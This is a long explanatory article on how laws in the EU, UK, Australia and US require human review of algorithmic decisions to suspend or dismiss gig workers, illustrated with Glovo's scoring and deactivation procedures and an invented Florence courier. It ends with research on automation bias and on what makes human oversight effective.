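# What the regulation of algorithmic management shows about meaningful human oversight

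## How software manages workers and where humans are meant to check it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to wholly or partly take over a manager's tasks of assigning, monitoring and evaluating work, setting pay, and disciplining and dismissing workers. Researchers have studied it mainly on ride-hailing and delivery apps, where a worker may never meet a manager, but ordinary employers use it too. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses, from drawing up schedules and tracking location to sanctioning poor performance, and finds at least one of them in most of the American and European firms it surveyed. The software need not involve AI. The term covers a rule that blocks an account on the day a driving licence expires as well as a machine-learning model that searches for fraud.

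Human managers have more left to do in some workplaces than in others. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) studies Amazon warehouses, where scanners and other devices track each worker's pace. Drawing on earlier warehouse research, it describes how algorithms score workers and how managers then use the scores as a basis for sanctioning or dismissing them. On a delivery app, the software may carry out almost all of these steps. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) covers both uses of software, since it defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on the worker.

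Legislators have responded by requiring a human somewhere in the process. European data protection law has done this since 2018 for some decisions made without human involvement, and newer labour laws go further. People concerned with the oversight of AI have reason to look at couriers and drivers, because human review has been a legal duty in this area for years and courts, regulators and unions have left records of what came of it. Those records are a way to check whether decisions changed when the law required a human.

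### One decision, from data to appeal

Samira, an invented courier, delivers meals by scooter in Florence for an invented app that works much as Glovo's did when Italian inspectors examined it in 2022 and 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision of the Italian data protection authority against Glovo's Italian company Foodinho, describes the real procedure in unusual detail.

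The first step is collecting data. While Samira is on a shift, the app records her position, even when she has another app open. Staff can find her on a live map, click on her icon to see her telephone number and vehicle, and click again to see her identity documents and the orders she has carried. The company also records how much cash she has collected, how customers have rated her, and which shifts she has booked and missed. According to Glovo's *Privacy Statement for Riders*, the data also include the phone's battery level and the content of messages to customers and support agents.

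Some of these data go into a score. Glovo's "excellence score" ran from 0 to 5 and covered the last 28 days on which the courier had used the platform. It had four components, each also running from 0 to 5, with weights that differed by city. In Florence the formula was, in outline:

score = 0.45 × orders delivered + 0.33 × customer rating + 0.17 × high-demand hours + 0.05 × attendance at booked shifts

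Suppose Samira has 3 for orders, 4 for ratings, 4 for high-demand hours and 5 for attendance, which gives her a score of 3.60. The high-demand hours were generally Saturday and Sunday dinner, so if she stops working weekend evenings and nothing else changes, that component drops to 0 and her score to 2.92. The real calculation had two further steps. It gave recent days more weight, and the company then rescaled results against the rest of the city's fleet. If the lowest courier had 4 and the highest had 5, the company stretched that range to 0–5, and a courier with 4.2 ended up with 1. A courier's score could therefore fall because other couriers had improved. The score affected access to the calendar where couriers booked their shifts, so a lower one could reduce Samira's income without anyone deciding to discipline her.

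Suspension worked differently. Foodinho told the inspectors that it did not block or deactivate Italian couriers for bad ratings, although "Bad rating" stayed on the list of possible reasons in its systems until February 2024. Some triggers were simple thresholds, such as a document's expiry date or the cash balance. Others were flags from user complaints or from the company's periodic database searches for misuse. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber nearly €825 million over deactivations for suspected fraud and for low ratings, after finding no human intervention in them. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals.

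Suppose a query flags Samira. Her location trace shows long stops near her home, which the company associates with couriers who lend their accounts to others. In fact her scooter had broken down. Under the Glovo procedure, she receives an email about potential misuse and has six days to reply, and the company suspends her account in the meantime. If she doesn't reply, a second email, known inside the company as the "termination letter", closes the account. If she does, the operations team reads her explanation and either reactivates her account or sends the same letter. A courier who is ill that week and misses the first email can lose her work without anyone hearing her side.

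Foodinho used a shorter procedure, a "block", when a courier had an expired document or too much cash. The courier received automatic instructions, and an employee then checked any documents the courier sent in. Foodinho deactivated 6,369 Italian accounts in 2022 and blocked 53,861. The number blocked exceeds the 36,545 couriers who had completed at least one order since that January, so it presumably includes repeat blocks or idle accounts.

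Notifying the worker is a separate step from making the decision, and it can go wrong even when a person has decided. In October 2022 a Glovo rider died after a road accident in Florence during a delivery. An employee switched off his account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The system offered no reason that fitted a death, so the employee chose "other". The system then automatically sent the dead rider a message falsely saying that he had lost his account for breaking the terms and conditions. The company blamed human error. Garante Privacy disagreed, because the system sent the same text at every change of status, whatever the cause, and the text did not mention that a courier could contest the change.

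### Why deactivation amounts to dismissal

Deactivation is the suspension or permanent removal of a worker's access to the app through which they get work. Formally, it may be no more than the end of a user account, since many platform workers are self-employed and have no job to lose. In practice, a courier who earns her living through one app and cannot log in is like an employee sent home without pay. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with a drivers' union in Washington State, describes deactivation as "algorithmic firing" of people who lack employees' legal protection against unfair dismissal.

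How closely a suspension resembles a dismissal depends on how much the worker relies on the platform. For a student who delivers on two evenings a month and has accounts with three apps, a suspension is a nuisance. Even for someone who works full time, a three-day block over an expired insurance certificate is less serious than a dismissal. But recent law has largely treated the two as comparable. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, a treaty that the United Nations' labour agency adopted in June 2026, deals with the suspension or deactivation of an account in the same article as the termination of employment, and prohibits both on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

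Washington's rules even treat the loss as lost wages. The driver is owed their average daily earnings over the twelve weeks before the deactivation, multiplied by the number of days without access, plus 12% interest. If Samira had earned €4,200 in those 84 days, or €50 a day, she would be owed €1,500 before interest for a wrongful suspension of thirty days.

### Where a person can check the software

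The law can put a human at several points in this sequence, and where it does so determines what that person can see and change.

Human sign-off means that a person approves a decision before it takes effect. Under the European Union directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. In Samira's case, an employee would look at the location trace before the suspension began, and if the employee had doubts, Samira would lose nothing. But the employee would have only the company's data, and can't tell from a location trace whether a scooter broke down or someone else was using the account. Foodinho also made about 165 blocks and deactivations a day in one country in 2022, and a person who has to approve that many may have little time for each.

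Whether a human makes the decision depends largely on which step counts as the decision. Glovo now tells its riders that a team member personally reviews each suspected fraud, asks for an explanation, and only then decides on any action regarding the account. In the procedure that the inspectors recorded in 2023, the account was already suspended while the company waited for the rider's explanation. Either the practice has changed since then, or the company does not regard a temporary suspension as an action regarding the account. The temporary suspension may itself be what harms a courier who needs the income to pay rent.

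Human review comes after the worker objects. Someone reconsiders the case, this time with Samira's account and perhaps the mechanic's receipt. The directive gives the platform two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. The reviewer knows more than the person who signed off, but the worker has already started losing income, and only workers who object get a review. The reviewer may also be the person who made the first decision, or a colleague of theirs.

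System oversight means periodic checks of how the whole system behaves. The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If a system has infringed workers' rights, the platform must change or withdraw it if necessary to prevent a repetition. Glovo had a problem of the kind such checks can catch. The company asked couriers for selfies to confirm their identity by facial recognition, but bugs sometimes closed the app during the check. The system logged a failed attempt, and couriers faced undeserved blocks. A reviewer looking at a single case would have seen a courier who failed an identity check, but the fault showed up across many cases. Foodinho suspended the checks in July 2022, then tested them again on part of the fleet, beginning with about 3% of active couriers.

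All of these people work for the company or on its behalf. Independent review takes the case to a body the company does not control, such as a court, a tribunal or an arbitrator. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe the process in Washington, where a deactivated driver can go to the union's resolution centre. The centre interviews the driver, asks the company for its reasons and tries to negotiate. Cases that do not settle go to a panel that includes a neutral third party acceptable to both sides. The panel applies a just-cause standard, which requires a good reason for deactivation, and can make binding decisions and award back pay. The company still has an advantage in evidence. Some drivers had lost all access to the app, and with it the earnings records they needed for their claims.

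At any of these points, the person's involvement may be only a formality. Human oversight is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and sometimes does change it. The European Union directive comes close to the first half of that definition. It requires that those who oversee the system have the competence, training and authority to override it, and it forbids the platform from punishing them for doing so. No statute can settle in advance whether they will ever override it.

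### What it would mean for human oversight to work

People who say a right to human review "works" may mean any of four outcomes, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

A company may comply with the rule on paper by mentioning human review in its privacy notice, providing an address to write to, and putting an employee's name beside each decision. These measures are fairly easy to verify, but they can all be in place even if the employee approves everything.

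The worker may be heard, which is a separate benefit. Organisers at the Washington union told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that drivers particularly value "feeling heard, understood, and respected". The organisers count it a success when a driver whose deactivation was justified at least comes to understand the reason. Samira could have a long, courteous conversation with someone who speaks her language and still lose her account.

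A worker who contests a decision may get it reversed, which is what most workers want. Reversals can be counted, so companies and unions like to quote the reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that are overturned. But the rate leaves out wrongful decisions that nobody contests. Suppose an app wrongly suspends 200 couriers in a month, and 50 of them appeal and 40 win. The reversal rate is 80%, but 160 wrongful suspensions stand. If nobody changes the rule that produced them, there will be about 200 more next month.

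Finally, the system may make fewer errors. The European Union directive requires a platform that has infringed a worker's rights to correct the decision and, as a separate duty, to take steps to avoid such decisions in future. A reduction in errors is the hardest of the four to establish, because somebody has to know which suspensions were wrong, including those that no one contested. A platform can also cut wrongful suspensions simply by suspending fewer people, but some of those it leaves alone will be lending out their accounts or pocketing the cash. If suspensions fall after a new law, the count alone therefore cannot show whether the platform's judgement has improved or it has merely raised its threshold.

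## What the laws require: explanation, contestation and human review

Laws that give workers access to a human differ in what triggers the right. Under European data protection law, workers have the right when no person made the decision. Under Australia's code and Seattle's ordinance, they have it when they lose their account, however the company made that decision. The trigger determines whether a company can escape the duty by changing how it makes decisions.

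### The European ban on decisions by software alone

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people not to be subjected to decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this as a prohibition in principle, although the wording suggests a right that somebody has to invoke. A company can therefore breach Article 22 even if nobody complains.

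There are three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A courier's consent means little when refusing would mean losing the work, so the contract exception matters most for platforms. A platform with tens of thousands of couriers could argue that it cannot run its contracts without automated suspensions. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the courier obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

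Article 22 requires the human intervention to come from "the controller", meaning the company that decides how to use the data. It sets no other requirements for the person who intervenes, such as training or independence from whoever set up the system, and the company need not lift the suspension in the meantime. Under the GDPR's general time limit, companies have one month to answer requests and can take two more in complex cases. Samira, the invented Florence courier, could wait three months without income for an answer, and the company would still be within that limit. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 add that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, but they do not bind courts. Fines for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever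 is higher.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The change would let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision, settling a long dispute about the word "necessary" in companies' favour. The amendments published on 24 July 2026 came from a separate proposal and changed the AI Act. MindLounge's explanatory article *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2 December 2026) still describes Article 22 in its original form, so the proposed change does not appear to have become law.

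### How a nominal human can remove the duty

Article 22 is weak because it applies only to decisions made without human involvement. A company may therefore avoid the article altogether by adding even a minimal human check between the software and the worker. The worker then has no right under Article 22 to human intervention or to contest the decision. She may also lose the GDPR's right to information about the system's logic, which the regulation guarantees only for fully automated decisions.

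Foodinho made roughly 165 blocks and deactivations a day in 2022. If an employee spent 30 seconds confirming each one, the work would take less than an hour and a half a day. If the employee instead spent 20 minutes on each, reading the courier's history, telephoning her and looking at the mechanic's receipt, the company would need 55 hours of work a day, or about seven full-time staff. A law that requires only that a human be involved is satisfied either way, so it gives the company no reason to pay for the six extra staff.

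Regulators' 2018 guidelines say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that a token gesture does not count. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in its 2023 ruling on Uber. But applying this test requires someone to find out what the employee who reviewed the decision actually did, and the company holds that evidence.

The Court of Justice avoided this problem in another way in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court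 that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that, if the agency were right, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have decided nothing and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

In platform work, the judgment matters most directly when an outside firm supplies the score, such as a vendor of fraud detection or identity checks. It is less clear how far it carries over to an app whose own staff act on the app's own score, because the gap that worried the Court arose from having two companies. If the reasoning does carry over, the decisive fact is how often the employee departs from the score, and only the company, not the courier, can count how often that happens.

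The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and since February 2026 a decision in the UK has counted as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no minimum for the reviewer's time or information, though ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. It also relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions, so the strict limits now cover only significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A company may automate other significant decisions if it informs the person and allows them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The prohibition is therefore weaker for a British courier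 than for an Italian one, although the British definition of human involvement is clearer.

### What an explanation has to contain

Workers can make little use of a right to contest a decision if they do not know what to contest. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but for years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons for the individual result.

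The Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The Court held that the person assessed can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough. The Court suggested that one acceptable method might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

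For example, the company could tell Samira that her excellence score is 2.92, and that it would have been 3.60 if she had kept working weekend evenings. That is short and she can act on it, but it leaves out how her score was rescaled against the rest of the fleet. Since the Court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, an adequate explanation would presumably have to include that step.

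Suspicions of fraud are harder to explain. If the company tells Samira that it suspended her over long stops near her home, she can produce the receipt for the scooter repair. If it tells her only "potential misuse", she has nothing specific to answer. But couriers who do lend out their accounts would also learn from the fuller explanation to avoid long stops near home. Companies make the same argument about trade secrets. The Court requires a company that claims secrecy to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company therefore cannot settle the question by refusing, but a worker who needs the answer within a week will not get it this way.

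### Rights that apply even when a human decides

The European Union's platform work directive avoids most of the threshold problem because its duties to explain and review also apply to decisions that software only supported. A platform therefore cannot avoid these duties by involving an employee in the decision. The directive's data protection rules, in Articles 7 to 11, also cover self-employed couriers, with one exception for business users. Articles 12 and 13, on health and safety and on consulting workers' representatives, cover only people in an employment relationship. The directive does not apply to conventional warehouses.

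Article 7 bans some uses of data even when humans oversee them. A platform may not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while the person is not working or offering to work, to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer characteristics such as health, religion or migration status.

For everything else, the directive sets out a sequence. By Samira's first working day, the platform must tell her the main parameters, and their relative importance, in the systems that directly affect her. These would include the weights in the excellence score. It must also tell her the grounds on which it suspends accounts. If it suspends hers, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can discuss the facts with a designated contact person. She or her representative can then request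 a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned reply.

The deadlines for review and correction are hard to reconcile. A platform whose decision infringes a worker's rights must correct it within two weeks of adopting it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. If Samira asks for a review on the tenth day, the platform has until the twenty-fourth to reply, but on a literal reading the deadline for correction passed on the fourteenth. A careful platform would therefore have to check its decisions for mistakes before anyone complained, though the drafters probably did not intend this.

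The requirements for the people involved are also uneven. The platform must provide enough overseers for the system, and the contact person must meet the same standard of competence, training and authority as they do. But Article 10(5) requires only that "a human being" take the decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its text requires a reply from the platform and does not specify who must reconsider the case, or that it must be someone other than the original decision-maker. Courts may well read more into these provisions. As written, the employee with 30 seconds per case could still satisfy Article 10(5), although the worker would keep her rights to reasons and review.

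Article 11 also excludes "business users", a category from an earlier EU regulation on online marketplaces. The category covers people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in the course of business. Read broadly, the exclusion could deny many self-employed workers the right to review. Ride-hailing drivers may keep that right, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service and not merely an online intermediary service. Freelancers who sell to consumers through an app that lets them set their own prices and conditions are more likely to lose it.

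The directive gives workers' representatives a larger role than the GDPR does. They receive the results of the evaluations every two years, and the platform must consult them before it introduces or substantially changes an automated system. They may bring in an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose the evidence it holds, including confidential material, which addresses the shortage of evidence that deactivated drivers in Washington complained of. If a worker shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform normally has to prove that it had another reason. Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of the directive's Articles 7 to 11, with the same maximum fines as for Article 22 of the GDPR.

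### Which countries met the deadline

Most workers cannot rely on these provisions yet, because most member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that three countries, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, had adopted the necessary laws, and that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Two days later, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), on the news site EUobserver, put the number that had adopted the laws at four.

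Lithuania accounts for the difference. Its parliament passed the changes on the day the lower count appeared, by 93 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to a parliamentary press release carried as ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the same three countries plus Lithuania. Four states had therefore legislated by the deadline. However, the directive required laws to be in force by then, and Lithuania's changes date from January, according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

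Haász reports that, among the other member states, Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive, and about ten more had finished consultations or published work plans. In the 23 countries without a full law, a courier generally cannot sue a private platform under the directive itself, because an unimplemented directive binds only the state. She can still use the GDPR if her case meets its threshold. The Commission can take late states to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

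### Australia's warning, notice and discussion

Australia based its rules on unfair dismissal law, and deactivating a worker triggers them. The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) has been in force since 25 February 2025. It applies to "employee-like" workers, who are not employees but depend on a platform in similar ways, once they have worked through it regularly for at least six months. Work counts as regular if it averages at least 60 paid hours a month or three days a week. Waiting time does not count towards the hours, so a courier who is logged in for 100 hours a month and spends half of them waiting does not work enough hours to qualify, though she may still qualify by days.

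The process usually begins with a written warning that gives the reason and a chance to fix the problem. If the problem continues, the platform sends a preliminary deactivation notice. The worker can respond in writing or orally, ask for a discussion with a representative of the platform, and bring a supporter such as a union official, though not a lawyer acting professionally. Under section 13(7), "a human representative" must then consider the response. The platform must make any further inquiries that are reasonably warranted before it drops the matter or ends the worker's access. It may end access only for a valid reason that it considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established.

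This involves a person once the worker's side is available but before the final decision, which neither pure sign-off nor review on appeal achieves. But the section does not require that person to have any particular training or authority. A human must consider the worker's response, but "the operator" makes the decision. The word "human" does not appear in the provision on the discussion either.

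Other sections weaken the protection further. The platform may suspend the account before it sends the preliminary notice, so the worker can lose income throughout the process. It can skip the warning if the conduct justifies immediate suspension, and a single customer complaint may be reasonable grounds for believing that it does. When a complaint would justify deactivation if true, the Code treats the reason as established if the worker does not reply or her reply lacks "adequate information". If a customer falsely accuses a courier of never delivering a meal, she may have nothing to offer but her denial, and the platform can lawfully remove her even if a human listens carefully to it.

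None of this process applies to serious misconduct. A platform should not have to warn a driver who has assaulted a passenger, but the exception removes the guaranteed human hearing in the cases where a mistaken accusation does the most damage. The worker can presumably still argue before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, that no serious misconduct took place, but only after losing the account.

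The Commission can order a platform to reactivate an unfairly deactivated worker and to make up lost pay. A platform that complied with the Code has a defence. The Code also defines what restoring an account means, which other laws leave open. The worker must regain the same access and data, and a ranking no lower than before. Without this rule, a courier could win her case but return with a ranking badly damaged by her suspension.

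### Seattle and Washington State: limits on the reasons

A competent, attentive and independent reviewer can still confirm a bad decision if the only question is whether the company followed its own rule. Suppose an app removes every courier whose rating drops below 4.7. A courier at 4.6 appeals, and the reviewer checks the rating and finds it correct. To overturn the deactivation, the reviewer needs a standard for judging the rule itself.

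Seattle has enforced its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance since January 2025. The workers covered include app-based delivery workers at large companies. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026), the grounds for deactivation must be reasonably related to the company's "safe and efficient operations". The company must publish its policy, give notice before most deactivations and provide the records on which it relies. A worker can challenge a deactivation inside the company, which must answer within 14 days. Someone with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the answer. This requirement defines the human reviewer more exactly than Article 22 does, and it applies whether software or a person made the first decision. As in Australia, the company does not have to give advance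 notice in the gravest cases, which the ordinance calls egregious misconduct.

Uber and Instacart sued to block the ordinance, arguing that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments at the preliminary stage. It found that the ordinance regulates conduct, namely unwarranted deactivation, and gives companies fair notice of which grounds for deactivation are acceptable.

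Seattle also had an earlier ordinance for ride-hailing drivers, with appeals to an outside panel. A 2022 state law replaced it with the Washington system of a drivers' resolution centre and a panel with a neutral member. This system gives drivers an enforceable just-cause standard and a reviewer outside the company, which does not have the final say. For Seattle's delivery workers, the company applies the standard first and city officials police it afterwards.

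### New York's audits without a reviewer

New York City's Local Law 144 gives candidates no right to have a human involved in the decision. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not cover dismissal, pay or the allocation of work.

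The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. This can reveal a pattern that someone reviewing applications one at a time would not notice. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may publish a poor one and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant gets neither reasons nor a review of the decision. Penalties are $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for each later one.

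The threshold problem arises here too. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if its score is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that describes the score as one of several equally weighted criteria can therefore conclude that the law does not require an audit. It is difficult for an applicant to find out whether recruiters really give the score no more weight than the other criteria.

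### The AI Act: designing systems that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the companies that develop the systems. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers or allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

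Article 26 requires an employer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to inform workers and their representatives before introducing the system at the workplace. Unlike the platform directive, these duties extend to warehouses and offices. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision, but the Act gives workers no right to have a human reconsider the result. The Act also covers only AI, so it would not normally apply to a fixed rule that blocks an account when a licence expires.

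Employers do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. Amendments published in July moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to MindLounge. From then, breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The laws compared

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. "Own staff" means the reviewer may be an employee of the company that made the decision.

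| Law | What triggers the duty | Which human, and when | What the worker learns | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (since 2018) | A significant decision by software alone | Own staff, on request | The logic actually applied to her data | Fine up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK Act of 2025 (rules since February 2026) | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Own staff, on request | Information about the decision | Fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
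| EU platform work directive (four states legislated on time) | A decision that software took or supported | A human decides on suspension; the platform answers a review request within two weeks | Main parameters in advance; written reasons by the day of suspension | GDPR-level fines; correction or compensation |
| Australian Code (since February 2025) | Deactivation for conduct or capacity, except serious misconduct | A "human representative" considers the response before the final decision | Reason in the warning and notices | Tribunal can order reactivation and lost pay |
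| Seattle ordinance (since January 2025) | Deactivation from a large app | A person with authority to reinstate certifies the answer within 14 days | The policy and the supporting records | City enforcement |
| Washington State system (law of 2022) | Deactivation of a ride-hailing driver | Panel with a neutral member, on appeal | The company's reasons, through the resolution centre | Binding decision; back pay |
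| New York Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | A screening tool that substantially assists or replaces discretion | None for the individual; an independent auditor each year | Notice and a public audit summary | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Use of a high-risk AI system at work | Trained overseers with authority, during use | Notice; an explanation under Article 86 | Fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

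## Theory and experiments on people who check automated decisions

Nearly all of these laws assume that a person who reviews an automated decision will notice if it is wrong and correct it. Researchers doubted this long before delivery apps existed, at first because of accidents in aircraft and power stations. Their doubts apply to different degrees to an employee who approves a courier's suspension before it takes effect and one who reconsiders it after the courier objects.

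### The argument that oversight mandates do harm

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green repeats a common criticism of the first group, that involving a human in name only is enough to escape the rule. Green criticizes the other two groups more radically, arguing that even officials with full authority to disagree with an algorithm are bad at telling when they should.

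Some of the evidence concerns automation bias, which can also mean failing to act because the system raised no alert. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction by frequently overriding algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Encouraging people to override more often would therefore not solve the problem, because they also override when they shouldn't.

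Green adds an older observation about automation, that an organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. If the software is right about 85 suspensions in 100 and an employee judging alone would be right about 75, an employee who overrules the software at every disagreement lowers accuracy to 75 in 100. The employee can improve on the software only by having information it lacks or by recognising the kind of case in which it tends to fail.

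Green also argues that oversight rules legitimize flawed systems. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may never do so. Green thinks the court should have examined whether the program was good enough to use at all. Green would require public agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

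This argument is strongest against human sign-off. Green defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces its result, and the studies Green relies on mostly concern people in that position. Green also rightly raises practical objections to review after the event, which is slow, burdens people whom the decision has already harmed, and requires a request that many of them don't know how to make. The further inference that reviewers will rarely improve the decision is less secure. A reviewer who hears from Samira, the invented courier, has her account of the broken scooter as well as the company's data. In one exception from Green's own evidence, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that predicts which children the authorities will remove from their homes.

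### The employee who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The operators had made it worse, but other people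 had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

The Glovo employee who closed a dead rider's account was in a similar position on a smaller scale, because the company blamed human error for a message that the system sent automatically. Rules that require a person to take each decision could make such blame more common. If an employee has 30 seconds to review each suspension and a court later finds one wrongful, the company can blame the employee who approved it. However, Elish writes about disasters that attract press coverage. A courier's suspension rarely does, so the blame may appear only in the employee's performance record.

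### What an effective overseer would need

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the criticism and set out four conditions that oversight must meet to work. The overseer needs causal power, meaning a real ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. The overseer also needs enough self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning a desire to prevent the harm.

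An employee at Samira's app could fail any of these tests. The button that restores an account may not work until a supervisor agrees. The screen may show the location trace and nothing about the scooter. The employee may be too tired to read the hundredth case of the day. Or the employee's bonus may depend on catching fraud, which gives them a reason to leave doubtful accounts closed. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates.

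On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Applied to Elish's cases, this means that someone without power or knowledge should not carry the blame, whatever their job title. Their definition is also more lenient than one that expects the overseer to change some results, since someone overseeing a faultless system could be effective without ever intervening. But when an app suspends thousands of couriers a year and a reviewer never disagrees, it is not realistic to explain this by saying the system is faultless.

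Later work turns these conditions into advice for employers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on job design research to add, for example, that overseers should be able to see their contribution as meaningful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong. It also recommends that overriding the system not harm an employee's career where managers measure how many cases each person completes. Of the laws compared earlier, the European Union's platform work directive comes closest to this, because it forbids platforms from punishing overseers for overriding a decision. But the directive may not protect an employee who falls behind a daily target because of careful checking, since any penalty might be for missing the target rather than for overriding a decision.

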